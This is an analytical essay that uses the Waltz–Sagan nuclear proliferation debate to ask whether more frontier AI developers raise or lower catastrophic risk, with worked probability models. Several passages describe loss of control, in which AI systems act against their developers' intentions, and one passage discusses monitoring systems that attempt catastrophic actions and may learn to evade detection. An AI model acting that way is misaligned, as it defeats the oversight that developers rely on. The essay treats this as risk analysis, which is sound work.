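# The nuclear proliferation debate as an analogy for the number of AI developers

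## What is the debate over nuclear spread, and why compare it with AI?

The nuclear proliferation debate is a dispute among international relations scholars over whether the spread of nuclear weapons to more states makes war more or less likely. Its best-known exchange was between the American political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan, and ran from the early 1980s until shortly before Waltz's death in 2013. People who study artificial intelligence now face a similar question. A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, others are trying to join them, and nobody has established whether each new entrant raises, lowers or barely changes the chance of a catastrophe.

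Waltz opened the exchange in 1981 with *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better*, a paper in the Adelphi series of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. He argued that nuclear weapons make war so destructive that the states involved become very cautious, and that new nuclear states would be as cautious as the old ones had been. He concluded that a gradual spread would make major war less likely. He thought rapid change could be unsettling, and called it fortunate that the weapons were spreading slowly.

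Waltz knew that nearly everyone disagreed with him. Most people, he wrote, reason that there is some chance of a nuclear weapon going off in anger or by accident, that the chance grows as more states hold such weapons, and that more is therefore worse. Many also worry that if few governments are responsible, more nuclear states will mean more irresponsible ones. Waltz objected that both arguments rest on dangers anyone can imagine and do little to establish how likely those dangers are.

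Sagan replied in the journal *International Security* in 1994. He argued that leaders may want to avoid nuclear war, but large organisations with their own routines and interests handle the weapons, and these organisations have accidents and do things that no leader chose. He expected more nuclear states to mean more accidents and more failures of deterrence, which is the prevention of an act by threatening a punishment that outweighs the gain. A year later he and Waltz presented both cases in a book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, which they revised in 2002 (often cited as 2003) and 2012. Writers on nuclear policy now speak of proliferation optimists, who side with Waltz on gradual spread, and proliferation pessimists, who expect more nuclear states to bring more nuclear use, by intent or by accident.

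Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a post on a specialist blog, recommends the book for teaching but calls the contest unfair, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. This is a little harsh on Waltz. He claimed that war becomes less likely as nuclear weapons spread, and one nuclear war would badly damage that claim without strictly refuting it. But the post is right about the stakes, because anyone choosing a policy has to care about a single failure.

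The dispute is about what happens if nuclear weapons spread, but it is easily confused with a dispute about whether they will. Arms Control Wonk's *Proliferation Optimism vs. Pessimism, Revisited*, an essay from some two decades after the joint book, judged that neither camp had won. It counted against the pessimists that cascades of new nuclear states had not come, and against the optimists that a wave of countries had started nuclear power programmes. Both observations are about how many governments want the bomb or the means to make it, so they are little evidence of whether a government that has the bomb becomes more careful.

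### The number of nuclear states

The number of states with nuclear weapons has grown from one in 1945 to nine now, though not steadily. The United States was the first, and the others are Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which tests how language models make decisions in nuclear scenarios, uses the same nine states for its cases of escalation.

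| Date | Change | Nuclear states |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States | 1 |
| 1949 | Soviet Union | 2 |
| 1952 | United Kingdom | 3 |
| 1960 | France | 4 |
| 1964 | China | 5 |
| 1967 | Israel (undeclared) | 6 |
| 1974 | India | 7 |
| about 1980 | South Africa (undeclared) | 8 |
| 1989–91 | South Africa dismantles its six weapons | 7 |
| 1991 | Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherit Soviet weapons | 10 |
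| 1996 | The last of those weapons return to Russia | 7 |
| 1998 | Pakistan tests | 8 |
| 2006 | North Korea tests | 9 |

*Waltz Responds*, a later answer to Sagan, gives the same sequence from 1991 onwards, with the number of nuclear states peaking at ten, falling to seven and then rising to nine. The count depends partly on conventions about which states to include and from what date. Pakistan could probably have assembled a weapon about ten years before its tests, and counting it from then raises the peak to eleven. Moscow kept the launch codes for the missiles in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, and if those three successor states are left out, the total has never gone above nine.

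Informed people had expected far more countries to get nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned of a world with many nuclear powers. Waltz gives Kennedy's figures as ten by 1970 and 15 to 20 by 1975, while Carl Robichaud, a nuclear risk specialist at the funder Longview Philanthropy, gives 15 to 25 by the 1970s in a 2023 article in Asterisk. The warning was based on a secret study from Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which listed eight states that might have the weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. By 1973, China and Israel had them. India tested a device in 1974 and South Africa built its weapons around 1980, but the other four never built any. An earlier forecast underestimated how fast the weapons would spread. A 1949 US intelligence report put the most likely date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953, but the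 Soviet Union tested one within months of the report.

Robichaud traces the high forecasts to a belief that the barriers to building a bomb were technical. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country physically able to make the bomb had so far resisted the temptation. If that pattern held, nuclear weapons would spread as reactors and enrichment plants did. That belief proved wrong, as some two dozen countries today keep part of the capacity in reserve without building a bomb.

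Robichaud and Waltz disagree about why they stop. Robichaud credits American and Soviet guarantees to allies, export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and above all a norm against acquiring the bomb, which grew up around the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Waltz gives the treaty no credit and holds that most countries feel secure enough without nuclear weapons. The two accounts overlap more than Waltz's wording suggests, since an ally under American protection feels secure partly because of that protection. On either account, governments that could have had nuclear weapons declined them because they offered too little. There is less reason to expect the same of AI, which, as Robichaud points out, has widespread civilian uses and promises enormous benefits, so the small number of nuclear states is a poor guide to how many AI developers there will be.

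### Who counts as an AI developer, and what could go wrong

A frontier AI developer is a company or state project that trains AI systems at or near the most capable level of its time. In October 2026 the main ones are all companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States are followed by a less settled group in China that includes DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Xiaomi. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two simultaneous AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. There are already about as many frontier companies as nuclear-armed states, but counting the countries they belong to puts AI roughly where nuclear weapons were in 1949, when only the United States and the Soviet Union had tested them.

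The group also has no clear boundary. A single test explosion shows that a state has the bomb, but AI has no equivalent event. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) uses the nuclear bomb as a metaphor for AI but acknowledges the metaphor's limits. The bomb came from a centralised and vastly expensive national project, and a society either has atomic weapons or does not. That is like a huge training effort by one state or large company, but not much like the gradual spread of risky capabilities, by several technical routes, to a great many firms, governments and members of the public. The comparison with nuclear states is therefore strongest for the few developers at the frontier and weak for the many people who use or copy what they make.

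An AI catastrophe, meaning harm on a civilisational scale, could result from misuse or loss of control, and the nuclear comparison fits one better than the other. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, for example to design a pathogen. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in a way that people cannot stop or reverse.

Misuse is the closer parallel to a nuclear attack, because someone decides to do it and a threat might change that person's mind. But that person often isn't the developer. The state that owns a warhead is normally the one that would fire it, whereas an AI company sells access to millions of strangers or publishes its model for anyone to run. The corresponding nuclear worry is Sagan's warning that terrorists might steal or buy a bomb in a world of many nuclear states. Waltz replied that terrorists were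 "a big annoyance" and thought them incapable of tearing society apart. His judgement assumes that weak groups stay weak. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, fear that AI systems capable of hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause catastrophe. The political scientist James Fearon, writing alongside Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, comes close to the same view, though he doubts that AI will free any great power from its vulnerability to nuclear retaliation. He sees the main danger in the spread of mass-casualty weapons and tools of subversion to individuals and small groups.

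Nobody chooses to lose control of an AI system. The closest nuclear events are an accidental detonation and a launch on a false alarm, but a nuclear weapon has no aims of its own. The threat of punishment can make a developer more careful beforehand, but it has no effect on the system once control is lost. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that one loss of control would be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) links both misuse and loss of control to the number of actors. Wide access to powerful AI puts dangerous tools in the hands of terrorists and rogue states. It also increases the number of actors able to do frontier development, which makes a coordinated pause harder to arrange and loss of control more likely. This second effect would remain even if every developer were equally careful, and it does not obviously fit Waltz's argument or Sagan's.

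### What the comparison has to show

People compare AI with nuclear weapons because both could do great harm, but that similarity is a weak reason to trust any particular lesson from nuclear history. An asteroid could also do civilisational damage, yet it can't be deterred. Applying Waltz's or Sagan's conclusion to AI requires showing that the process behind it among nuclear states also operates among AI developers. If nuclear states hold back because the victim could retaliate, that lesson applies only if somebody could retaliate against an AI developer for the act in question and the developer expects this. If military organisations mishandle warheads because of how large organisations behave, that lesson applies only if AI companies behave similarly.

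Others ask less of the analogy. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that draws on the nuclear domain to give advice about AI. In the resulting review of 43 works, Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, sorts them by the problem they address:

- the early development of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control, the Baruch Plan
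- security risks and strategy between rival powers
- international institutions and agreements, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as the favourite model
- domestic safety regulation, where the precedent is usually the nuclear power station and not the bomb

Hatz's central finding is that much of this work uses the analogy in ways that do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. Nuclear history provides a vocabulary for strategic problems and warnings about failed policies. It also makes radical proposals respectable, because serious people once made equally radical proposals about the bomb.

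That seems right about those uses, which don't infer an effect from a cause. One can borrow the idea of deterrence to ask whether AI developers deter one another, and learn something even if the answer is no. But the argument that more AI developers would make the world safer because more nuclear states did is a causal inference, and it has no support unless the same cause operates in both cases.

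As Hatz describes them, none of the 43 works applies the dispute between Waltz and Sagan to the number of AI developers. Neither man appears in the review or its references. Two of the works address related questions. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model races for risky technologies and find that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In their model, spending on safety can even raise the risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) propose an adapted non-proliferation treaty that would permit a limited spread of advanced AI, with norms of use and shared benefits. Both works bear on the number of developers, but the first focuses on how close the competitors are and the second on the rules that should accompany a permitted spread. Maas, in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*,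 uses Charles Perrow's idea of the normal accident, which arises from unforeseen interactions in a complex, tightly coupled system. Sagan built on the same idea, but Maas applies it to the control of military AI and does not address the number of developers. Hendrycks and colleagues build a national strategy around deterrence and non-proliferation without citing Waltz or Sagan.

Hatz's selection rules may explain some of this. They exclude any work that makes no recommendation about AI, which could rule out a purely theoretical paper on the number of actors. Still, the gap extends beyond the 43. Sarah Kreps and her colleagues include prominent scholars of deterrence, and their shared reference list includes the Cold War strategists Thomas Schelling and Glenn Snyder but neither Waltz nor Sagan. Their sharpest disagreement is over speed. Kreps holds that a faster and more transparent race could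 be more stable, since it would shorten the period in which rivals have to guess at one another's abilities. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that racing makes companies cut corners on safety. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* does cite the 2012 edition of Waltz and Sagan's joint book, but it examines the choices that AI models make about nuclear weapons, not how many companies build such models.

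## How does the number of actors change the total risk?

The common worry about more nuclear states, that each one is another chance for something to go wrong, has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that each of N actors has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given period, and that one catastrophe is enough. Suppose also that their risks are independent, so that learning how one actor fared would not change the odds for the rest. The period passes safely only if every actor gets through it. Each does so with probability 1 − p, and all N do so with probability (1 − p)^N. The total risk is what remains:

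P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the per-actor risk, p, is 2%, the total risk is 2% for one actor, 9.6% for five and 18.3% for ten. The 2% is an illustration, not an estimate for any state or company. The total grows a little more slowly than the number of actors because the formula counts a period in which more than one actor fails as a single catastrophe. The tenth actor therefore adds 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2 for the first.

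Extra time has the same effect as extra actors. Ten actors that each run a 2% annual risk for one year create the same total risk as one actor that runs it for ten years. In *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2002) applies this point to the absence of nuclear war so far. If the chance of deterrence failing is low but above zero, nuclear states may simply have had too few dealings with each other to produce a failure. With enough such states and enough time, a failure becomes likely. Knopf quotes the political scientist Peter Feaver's remark that a theory of deterrence that correctly predicted peace 99.5% of the time would belong in social science's hall of fame but would still be wrong 0.5% of the time. If each prediction covers a separate crisis, the chance of at least one failure passes 50% at the 139th crisis.

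Actors rarely have equal risks, and unequal risks are easier to combine as hazard rates. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast AI development should go, uses these rates. A monthly hazard rate measures how likely the catastrophe is in the coming month if it hasn't happened yet. Adding the rates over any period gives a total H, which corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which is a probability of about 11%. Independent hazards also add up across actors, so the same total can include a careful state and a careless one.

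Knopf reads Sagan as claiming only that deterrence will fail at some point, which the formula implies for any p above zero, given enough time. Waltz can accept the formula and still argue that p changes when a new nuclear state appears.

### How much more careful must everyone become?

If nuclear weapons make governments cautious, their spread has two opposite effects on the total risk. There are more actors, but each may be less dangerous. The economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator wrote about the problem in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (1981). In *Proliferation and the Probability of War: A Cardinality Theorem* (1996), they showed why the usual arguments cannot settle it. Even if the chance that any one nation starts a deliberate nuclear war falls as more nations arm, a model must predict the size of that fall to determine whether the total rises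 or falls. "Cardinality" refers to this need for an amount and not just a direction. Brito and Intriligator thought that most models in economics and political science could not supply the amount, and they advised caution about the whole formal debate.

Their abstract does not say how large the fall must be, but the independent-actor formula gives an answer. Let per-actor risk be p when there are N actors and p′ when there are N + 1. Total risk stays the same if

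(1 − p′)^(N + 1) = (1 − p)^N

For small risks, the left side is close to 1 − (N + 1)p′ and the right side to 1 − Np, so p′ is close to pN/(N + 1). When one actor joins N others, each actor's risk therefore has to fall by about one part in N + 1 for the total risk to break even. Going from nine nuclear states to ten requires a fall of about 10%, for example from 2% to 1.8%.

For total risk to stay the same, each actor's risk must halve when a second actor joins and fall by a quarter when a fourth joins, so later entrants are easier to offset than early ones. But these reductions accumulate, and for ten actors to be as safe as one, each has to be about 90% safer than the single actor was.

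Waltz expected new nuclear states to be as cautious as the old ones, but that alone would not stop total risk from rising. If nine states each run a 2% risk and a tenth joins with the same risk, the total goes up from 16.6% to 18.3%, provided the nine carry on as before. For the total to stay level, the tenth state's arrival would have to make the other nine about 11% safer, or 22% safer if the newcomer is twice as dangerous as they were. Even if the newcomer had only a tenth of their risk, the nine would need to become about 1% safer. The optimist therefore has to make a claim about how a new nuclear state changes the behaviour of others, as well as how it behaves itself.

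Brito and Intriligator also thought nuclear war was more likely to start through an accident or other inadvertent behaviour than by a deliberate decision. This makes break-even harder to reach if caution mainly affects decisions. Suppose accidents make up four-fifths of each state's risk and greater caution reduces only the rest. Each state's risk of starting a deliberate war would then have to halve for the total to stay the same after a tenth state acquires nuclear weapons. If accidents make up more than nine-tenths of the risk, even eliminating deliberate nuclear war would not be enough. Optimists would reject the premise that caution mainly affects decisions. As Knopf summarises their argument, the horror of nuclear war gives states every incentive to guard against accidents and unauthorised use too, in which case caution lowers both parts of the risk.

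A 10% fall in nuclear risk would be too small to detect. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has long argued for quantifying nuclear risk, points out that even estimates good to only one or two orders of magnitude can be useful, because they may be enough to tell whether deterrence would fail once in 100 million years or often enough to worry about. But an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten cannot show whether risk has dropped by a tenth. The historical record can't show this either, since no war between nuclear states has ever turned nuclear. Knopf suspects that the record alone could settle the debate only after perhaps several nuclear wars, and detecting a 10% difference would take far more. If wars came at random at a steady rate, there would have to be more than 700 in each of two periods for the difference to stand out clearly from chance.

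This much precision matters only if the true effect lies near the threshold. Many optimists believe the effect is far larger, with the risk of war between nuclear states close to zero. They also expect nuclear weapons to prevent large conventional wars, and that benefit might justify some rise in nuclear risk. Knopf grants that this trade-off exists, but argues that spreading nuclear weapons is clearly the better policy only if the chance of nuclear war is too close to zero to plausibly cancel the benefit. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much nuclear risk to tolerate in exchange for fewer conventional wars.

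### When the danger lies between pairs

Deliberate war takes at least two sides, so it may make more sense to count pairs of states than states. The political scientists Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, assume that a conflict may go nuclear if only one side has nuclear weapons, and that fear of retaliation makes this unlikely if both do. The dangerous pairs are then those with one nuclear member. As more states get nuclear weapons, the chance that a conflict between two states goes nuclear first rises, then falls, and reaches zero when every state has them.

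Counting the mixed pairs shows how late the decrease comes. If n out of N states are armed, there are n(N − n) mixed pairs among N(N − 1)/2 pairs altogether, and the share of mixed pairs is

2n(N − n) / (N(N − 1))

The United Nations has 193 members, and nine of them have nuclear weapons. Of the 18,528 possible pairs of members, 1,656 (8.9%) are mixed, meaning that one state has nuclear weapons and the other does not. A tenth nuclear state would no longer form mixed pairs with the other nine, but it would form 183 new ones with the remaining non-nuclear states, raising the share to 9.9%. The share would peak at about half, when about half of all states had nuclear weapons, and would not drop below today's level until 185 states had them.

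Bueno de Mesquita and Riker still saw merit in a selective spread. They acknowledged the dangers of proliferation but thought they might be smaller than the dangers of asymmetry, where one side has nuclear weapons and the other does not. The share of mixed pairs gives every pair equal weight, although most pairs of states have nothing to fight about. Pakistan's bomb created well over a hundred mixed pairs, nearly all of them with countries it would never fight, but it ended the asymmetry with India, its main rival. If one weights each pair by its chance of fighting, arming one well-chosen state can reduce the total.

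This depends on armed pairs being very safe. A fully armed world would have so many of them that it would be safer than today's only if each carried less than about one-eleventh of the risk of a mixed pair. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker thought the evidence showed that deterrence works as they assumed. A more recent model, *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, shows how some risk could remain. Two states are in a crisis over something that neither would deliberately start a nuclear war to get, but they may fight over it with conventional forces, and the fighting may escalate by accident. A tenth nuclear state would raise the number of armed pairs from 36 to 45. If those pairs carry this kind of risk, the risk in each would have to fall by 20%, not 10%, to keep the total risk of accidental escalation the same.

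None of this applies when an AI developer can cause the catastrophe alone. Arming the second state in a pair helps because the first then has to fear retaliation, but a rival with an equally capable system does nothing to stop a developer from losing control of its own. In Bueno de Mesquita and Riker's model, the risk within a pair drops to almost nothing once both sides are armed, whereas if two independent AI developers each have a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe, the risk that at least one does is nearly 4%. The reasoning about pairs would apply again if the fear was that a state with advanced AI would attack or coerce one without it. Someone with that fear might reasonably want both to have it, but they would have to accept a second chance of losing control.

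### Hazards that developers share

The assumption that risks are independent is also doubtful for AI developers. They may all use the same training method, or rely on safety tests that miss the same fault. If the method is dangerous enough, the first company to push it far enough causes the catastrophe, and the number of other companies using it makes little difference. The fear before the 1945 atomic test that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere was similar, because the physics would have been the same whoever ran the test.

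One can separate a shared hazard, with probability c, from each developer's own hazard, with probability q. Either the shared hazard strikes, or it does not and at least one developer fails for reasons of its own:

P = c + (1 − c)(1 − (1 − q)^N)

If c is 5% and q is 1%, which are again illustrative values, the total risk is 5.95% with one developer and 14% with ten. If the whole 5.95% were independent from one developer to the next, the total risk with ten would be 46%. The table below compares these two cases with the original 2% example.

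| Number of actors | Independent, 2% each | Shared 5%, own 1% each | Independent, 5.95% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.95% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 7.8% | 16.8% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.7% | 26.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 14.1% | 45.9% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 22.3% | 70.7% |

The risk from one developer, or the total risk from a group, is not enough to calculate how much another developer would add, because that also depends on how much of the risk is shared. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies develop AI at full speed for 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. The paper describes its inputs as a scenario rather than estimates, and also tries a lower figure of 25%. If the 75% comes entirely from a shared hazard, a fourth company adds no risk. If it comes from three equal and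 independent risks of 37%, a fourth company raises the total to 84%. Starting from 25%, the fourth company adds either nothing or about seven percentage points.

Economic models of AI development often assume that a catastrophe would harm all the players, which is easy to confuse with assuming that their failures share a cause. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe hits every player alike, whoever causes it. A large nuclear war could also ruin countries that had no part in it, but this shared harm would not make the accidents that might start one any less separate. How the number of developers changes the total risk depends on whether they would fail for the same reason.

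In the two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the risk is closer to having a common cause. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, anywhere from a pause to full speed, and the hazard depends on how far the more capable firm's technology has moved beyond what is safe. The firm that is behind adds no hazard of its own. If that is right, a tenth developer changes the total risk only if it makes the leader go faster or slower, or takes the lead itself.

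That seems to understate the risk from developers who are behind, if their systems are dangerous in themselves. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the hazard that builds up each month while a system of a given capability is in the world from the hazard that comes with each gain in capability. The monthly hazard probably does grow with the number of developers, since each developer's deployed systems have their own opportunities to act against that developer's intentions. How the number of developers affects the hazard from capability gains depends on whether a second company reaching the same level faces the same danger again or can learn from the first.

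When one developer's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, diversity in developers' methods can increase the total risk. If ten developers use the same method and it has a 5% chance of causing catastrophe, the total risk is 5%. If they use ten unrelated methods, each with the same 5% chance, the total risk is about 40%. Engineers like backups that work on different principles because one fault is then unlikely to disable them all, but this protects only against disasters that one working backup can prevent. Diversity among AI developers would help only if it did something further, such as making the individual methods safer or letting one company's system contain the damage from another's.

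The total risk can be slightly higher than it would be if the actors' risks were independent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which discusses different kinds of AI risk rather than the number of developers, notes that risks may be anti-correlated. For instance, learning that a takeover by misaligned AI is unrealistic might make catastrophic misuse more likely. When risks are mutually exclusive, they add up, so ten actors with a 2% risk each could reach 20%, compared with 18.3% under independence. Overlap between the risks can lower the total by much more, down to 2% if all ten actors could fail only together.

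Actors may also respond to one another's failures. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) consider a single company that runs a very large number of AI systems. Even if each system posed only a tiny risk, the independent formula would make disaster look almost certain. They explain that this is misleading, because a developer that catches one system attempting something catastrophic will react. If it then withdraws all its systems, the catastrophe happens only if an attempt succeeds before any is caught. However many independent attempts there are, the probability of this is at most the chance that an attempt succeeds divided by the chance that it either succeeds or is caught. If each attempt has, again as an illustration, a 1% chance of succeeding and a 4% chance of being caught, that limit is 20%. If nobody reacted, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of catastrophe.

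Clymer and colleagues add that the attempts are not really independent, since a system whose attempt goes unnoticed may learn how to do better next time. A company can also withdraw its systems after a scare, but this limits the total risk only if its competitors hear about the scare and stop too.

No one can yet put reliable numbers into these formulas for AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares AI models' estimates of the total risk with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' median was 5%, but the middle 90% of their estimates ran from 0% to 70%. The models' estimates varied far less, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%, but they are hardly independent because the models were trained on much the same text. Estimating how much of the total risk developers share and how much each one adds is even harder.

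Much of the dispute over how many companies should build frontier AI nonetheless depends on how the risk divides between a shared hazard and risks specific to each developer. The case for keeping the number small assumes that a good part of the danger is specific to each developer and that newcomers do not make the others much safer. That case is stronger if competition erodes safety standards, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman argued in 2016, because each developer's risk then rises with the number of developers. If the number hardly matters, the shared hazard must be much larger than the developers' separate risks combined. In the example with c at 5% and q at 1%, going from ten developers to one still cuts the total from 14% to 6%, but nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared method.

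The argument that more developers would make AI safer requires a stronger assumption. A tenth developer's entry would have to lower each developer's own hazard by more than 10%, or lower the shared hazard, perhaps because the newcomer finds a flaw that the other nine had missed. With the same illustrative numbers, the newcomer would have to lower the shared hazard from 5% to about 4% just to offset the risk it adds.

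## Why did Waltz expect more nuclear states to be safer, and would it work on AI developers?

An extra actor makes the world safer only if its arrival makes the others more careful, by enough to offset the risk it adds. Waltz argued that a new nuclear state does this. When a country gets the bomb, a government that could once have attacked it with bearable losses might now lose several cities if it tried. The new nuclear state becomes more careful too, because its weapon makes others nervous and it would face punishment for using it.

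### Why a few warheads might be enough

Waltz distinguishes defence from deterrence. A strong defence discourages an attack because the attack will probably fail. A deterrent force offers no protection, but it can punish the attacker afterwards. Nuclear weapons suit deterrence because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army.

Waltz also argued that nuclear weapons make the worst outcome of a war easier to foresee. Conventional wars are hard to predict, and leaders often talk themselves into them. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War expecting an easy victory over Russia, and Japan attacked the United States in 1941 hoping that the Americans would tire and settle within a year or two. Leaders take such gambles more readily when they expect even defeat to be bearable. A leader facing a nuclear enemy may be no better at predicting how a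 war would go, but the worst outcome is obvious. The enemy can badly damage at least as many cities as it has deliverable warheads, and a leader doesn't need to know whether that means two cities or ten to be deterred.

Nor does the attacker have to be certain of retaliation. Suppose that an attack brings a gain G if the victim does not retaliate and a loss L if it does, and that the attacker puts the chance of retaliation at q. The attack is worth making only if

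q < G / (G + L)

If the loss would be 1,000 times the gain, even a 0.1% chance of retaliation makes the attack not worth the risk. This calculation captures Waltz's claim that a low probability of a devastating reply is enough to deter, though he gave no such formula and thought that trying to compute the losses from a nuclear war missed the point. His claim also helps explain how deterrence can work when a country that has just suffered a nuclear attack would gain nothing by retaliating and might bring more warheads down on itself. The country might hold back for those reasons, but an attacker couldn't count on it.

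If a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack, a small arsenal is enough too, provided that some of it could survive. To disarm even a weak nuclear state, an attacker must know how many warheads it has and where they all are, and be sure that nobody will move or fire them first. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not promise to destroy all of them. Waltz suggested that a new nuclear state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies, and let its enemies suspect that it had more. He added that the state must not have to fire its weapons early, on what might be a false alarm, to avoid losing them, and that the weapons must not go off by accident or without authority. He thought any state able to build a bomb could meet these conditions.

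The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the 2002 edition of Waltz's book with Sagan, objects that wars often have no clear attacker who could be deterred. In 1939 neither Hitler nor the British government wanted a war with the other over Poland, but each hoped the other would back down. If both countries had been nuclear powers, it is unclear which would have given way. The review adds that a leader who believed Waltz might exploit the other side's caution by making nuclear threats, and that the side more willing to run risks would then tend to win.

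This is a good objection to the idea that nuclear weapons make everyone equally cautious. Waltz partly answered it by arguing that nuclear states would gauge whose interests were more vital and avoid fighting over them. His argument also requires only that war become less likely than it was, which can be tested statistically. But it still leaves some risk of war, which anyone adding nuclear states to the world has to count.

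### Unstable governments and reckless rulers

Waltz also answered people who accept that deterrence worked between the United States and the Soviet Union but doubt that it would work on an unstable dictatorship. He argued that unstable governments are the least likely to build a bomb, because a weapons programme takes years of steady administration, while their leaders are preoccupied with short-term survival and their ambitious officers would rather command troops. If a country fell apart after building a bomb, he could not see whom the rival factions would use it against. He acknowledged that one side in a civil war might fire on the other's stronghold, but he called this a national tragedy, not an international one.

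Waltz also did not need rulers to be rational. In 1981, the standard examples of dangerous rulers were Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya. But Amin stopped goading Britain once it looked as if British troops might come, and Qaddafi accepted mediation in 1977 after Libya and Egypt had exchanged raids. Waltz adopted the political scientist Shai Feldman's point that such rulers are "sensitive to costs". They want to keep a country to rule, which is enough for deterrence to work.

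Hitler is the hardest case for Waltz's argument. Waltz thought that nuclear weapons would have deterred him in 1939, when he had much to lose and his generals might have disobeyed him. But he found it just as easy to believe that Hitler would have used nuclear weapons in 1945, with enemy armies closing in. Waltz answered that a defeated ruler may lose his authority (Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare early that year and nobody acted on it), and that no one would push a nuclear state that close to defeat. He may be right about states, but his answer implies that threats do little to deter someone who has nothing left to lose.

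Waltz accepted this partly because he thought a nuclear war between small states would stay local. If such states used their weapons, he wrote, "the world will not end." In *Nuclear myths and political realities*, Waltz (1990) went further and rejected the common belief that a breakdown of deterrence would mean Armageddon. His case for more nuclear states therefore allows for an occasional failure of deterrence, whereas an AI catastrophe, by definition, would not stay local.

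### Two great powers and a slow spread

Waltz also held that a world with two great powers is safer than one with many, which is surprising from someone who welcomed more nuclear states. Each of the two powers knows where the danger lies and has only one rival's strength to measure. When there are three or more, alliances shift and governments miscalculate because they can't be sure who will side with whom.

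Waltz saw no contradiction because a bomb does not make a state a great power. Being a great power also takes a large economy, population and conventional army, and in 1981 only the United States and the Soviet Union had enough of all of these. Small nuclear arsenals also can't be combined the way armies can, because no government will let an ally decide whether to start a nuclear war on its behalf. The lesser nuclear states therefore could not join together to upset the balance between the two great powers. On this view, more nuclear states would mean more countries that are dangerous to attack, but there would still be only two great powers.

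A state can have nuclear weapons without becoming a great power, but this may be harder with advanced AI. Karl Mueller, writing on deterrence in the 2025 RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, lists explosive economic growth and overwhelming military power among the things enthusiasts expect from advanced AI. If the enthusiasts are right, reaching the frontier could make a state a great power, and more AI states could produce the world of many great powers that Waltz thought dangerous. He described such a world as having too many powers for anyone to see what is going on and too few for anyone to ignore it. He was writing about states, but the description fits the handful of frontier AI companies quite well.

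Waltz's other condition was that nuclear weapons spread slowly, so that governments had time to learn what the weapons did and did not allow them to do. It helped that a nuclear deterrent becomes obsolete slowly. The British battleship Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete in 1906, but a new missile does not stop an old one from reaching a city. A nuclear state can therefore decide that it has enough weapons and get used to its position.

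AI developers have no obvious point at which they have enough. Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that the Cold War powers had a long time to work out deterrence, while the position among AI companies can change in weeks or months. Kreps, as mentioned earlier, would not accept that slower is safer. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, notes that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, took years or decades to spread through economies, so governments may have more time to adapt to the use of AI than the pace of new models suggests. But a loss of control could come before AI is widely used.

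### Four conditions

Waltz's argument can only carry over to AI developers if four things are true of them:

- Somebody deliberately does the harmful act.
- That actor can foresee a cost that outweighs the gain.
- The victim, or someone on its side, can impose that cost after the attack.
- The actor is in command of its weapon, so that a decision not to use it settles the matter.

The last condition seems too obvious to state for nuclear weapons. Waltz comes closest to stating it when he requires that weapons be safe from accidental and unauthorised use.

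### A state that uses AI against a rival

A state's deliberate use of AI against a rival can meet all four conditions. Suppose a government considers using an AI system to shut down an enemy's power grid. The government would be choosing to attack, it could foresee that the enemy might hit back, and if its system works as intended, it could also choose to leave the grid alone. If the enemy has nuclear weapons, Waltz's argument applies almost unchanged.

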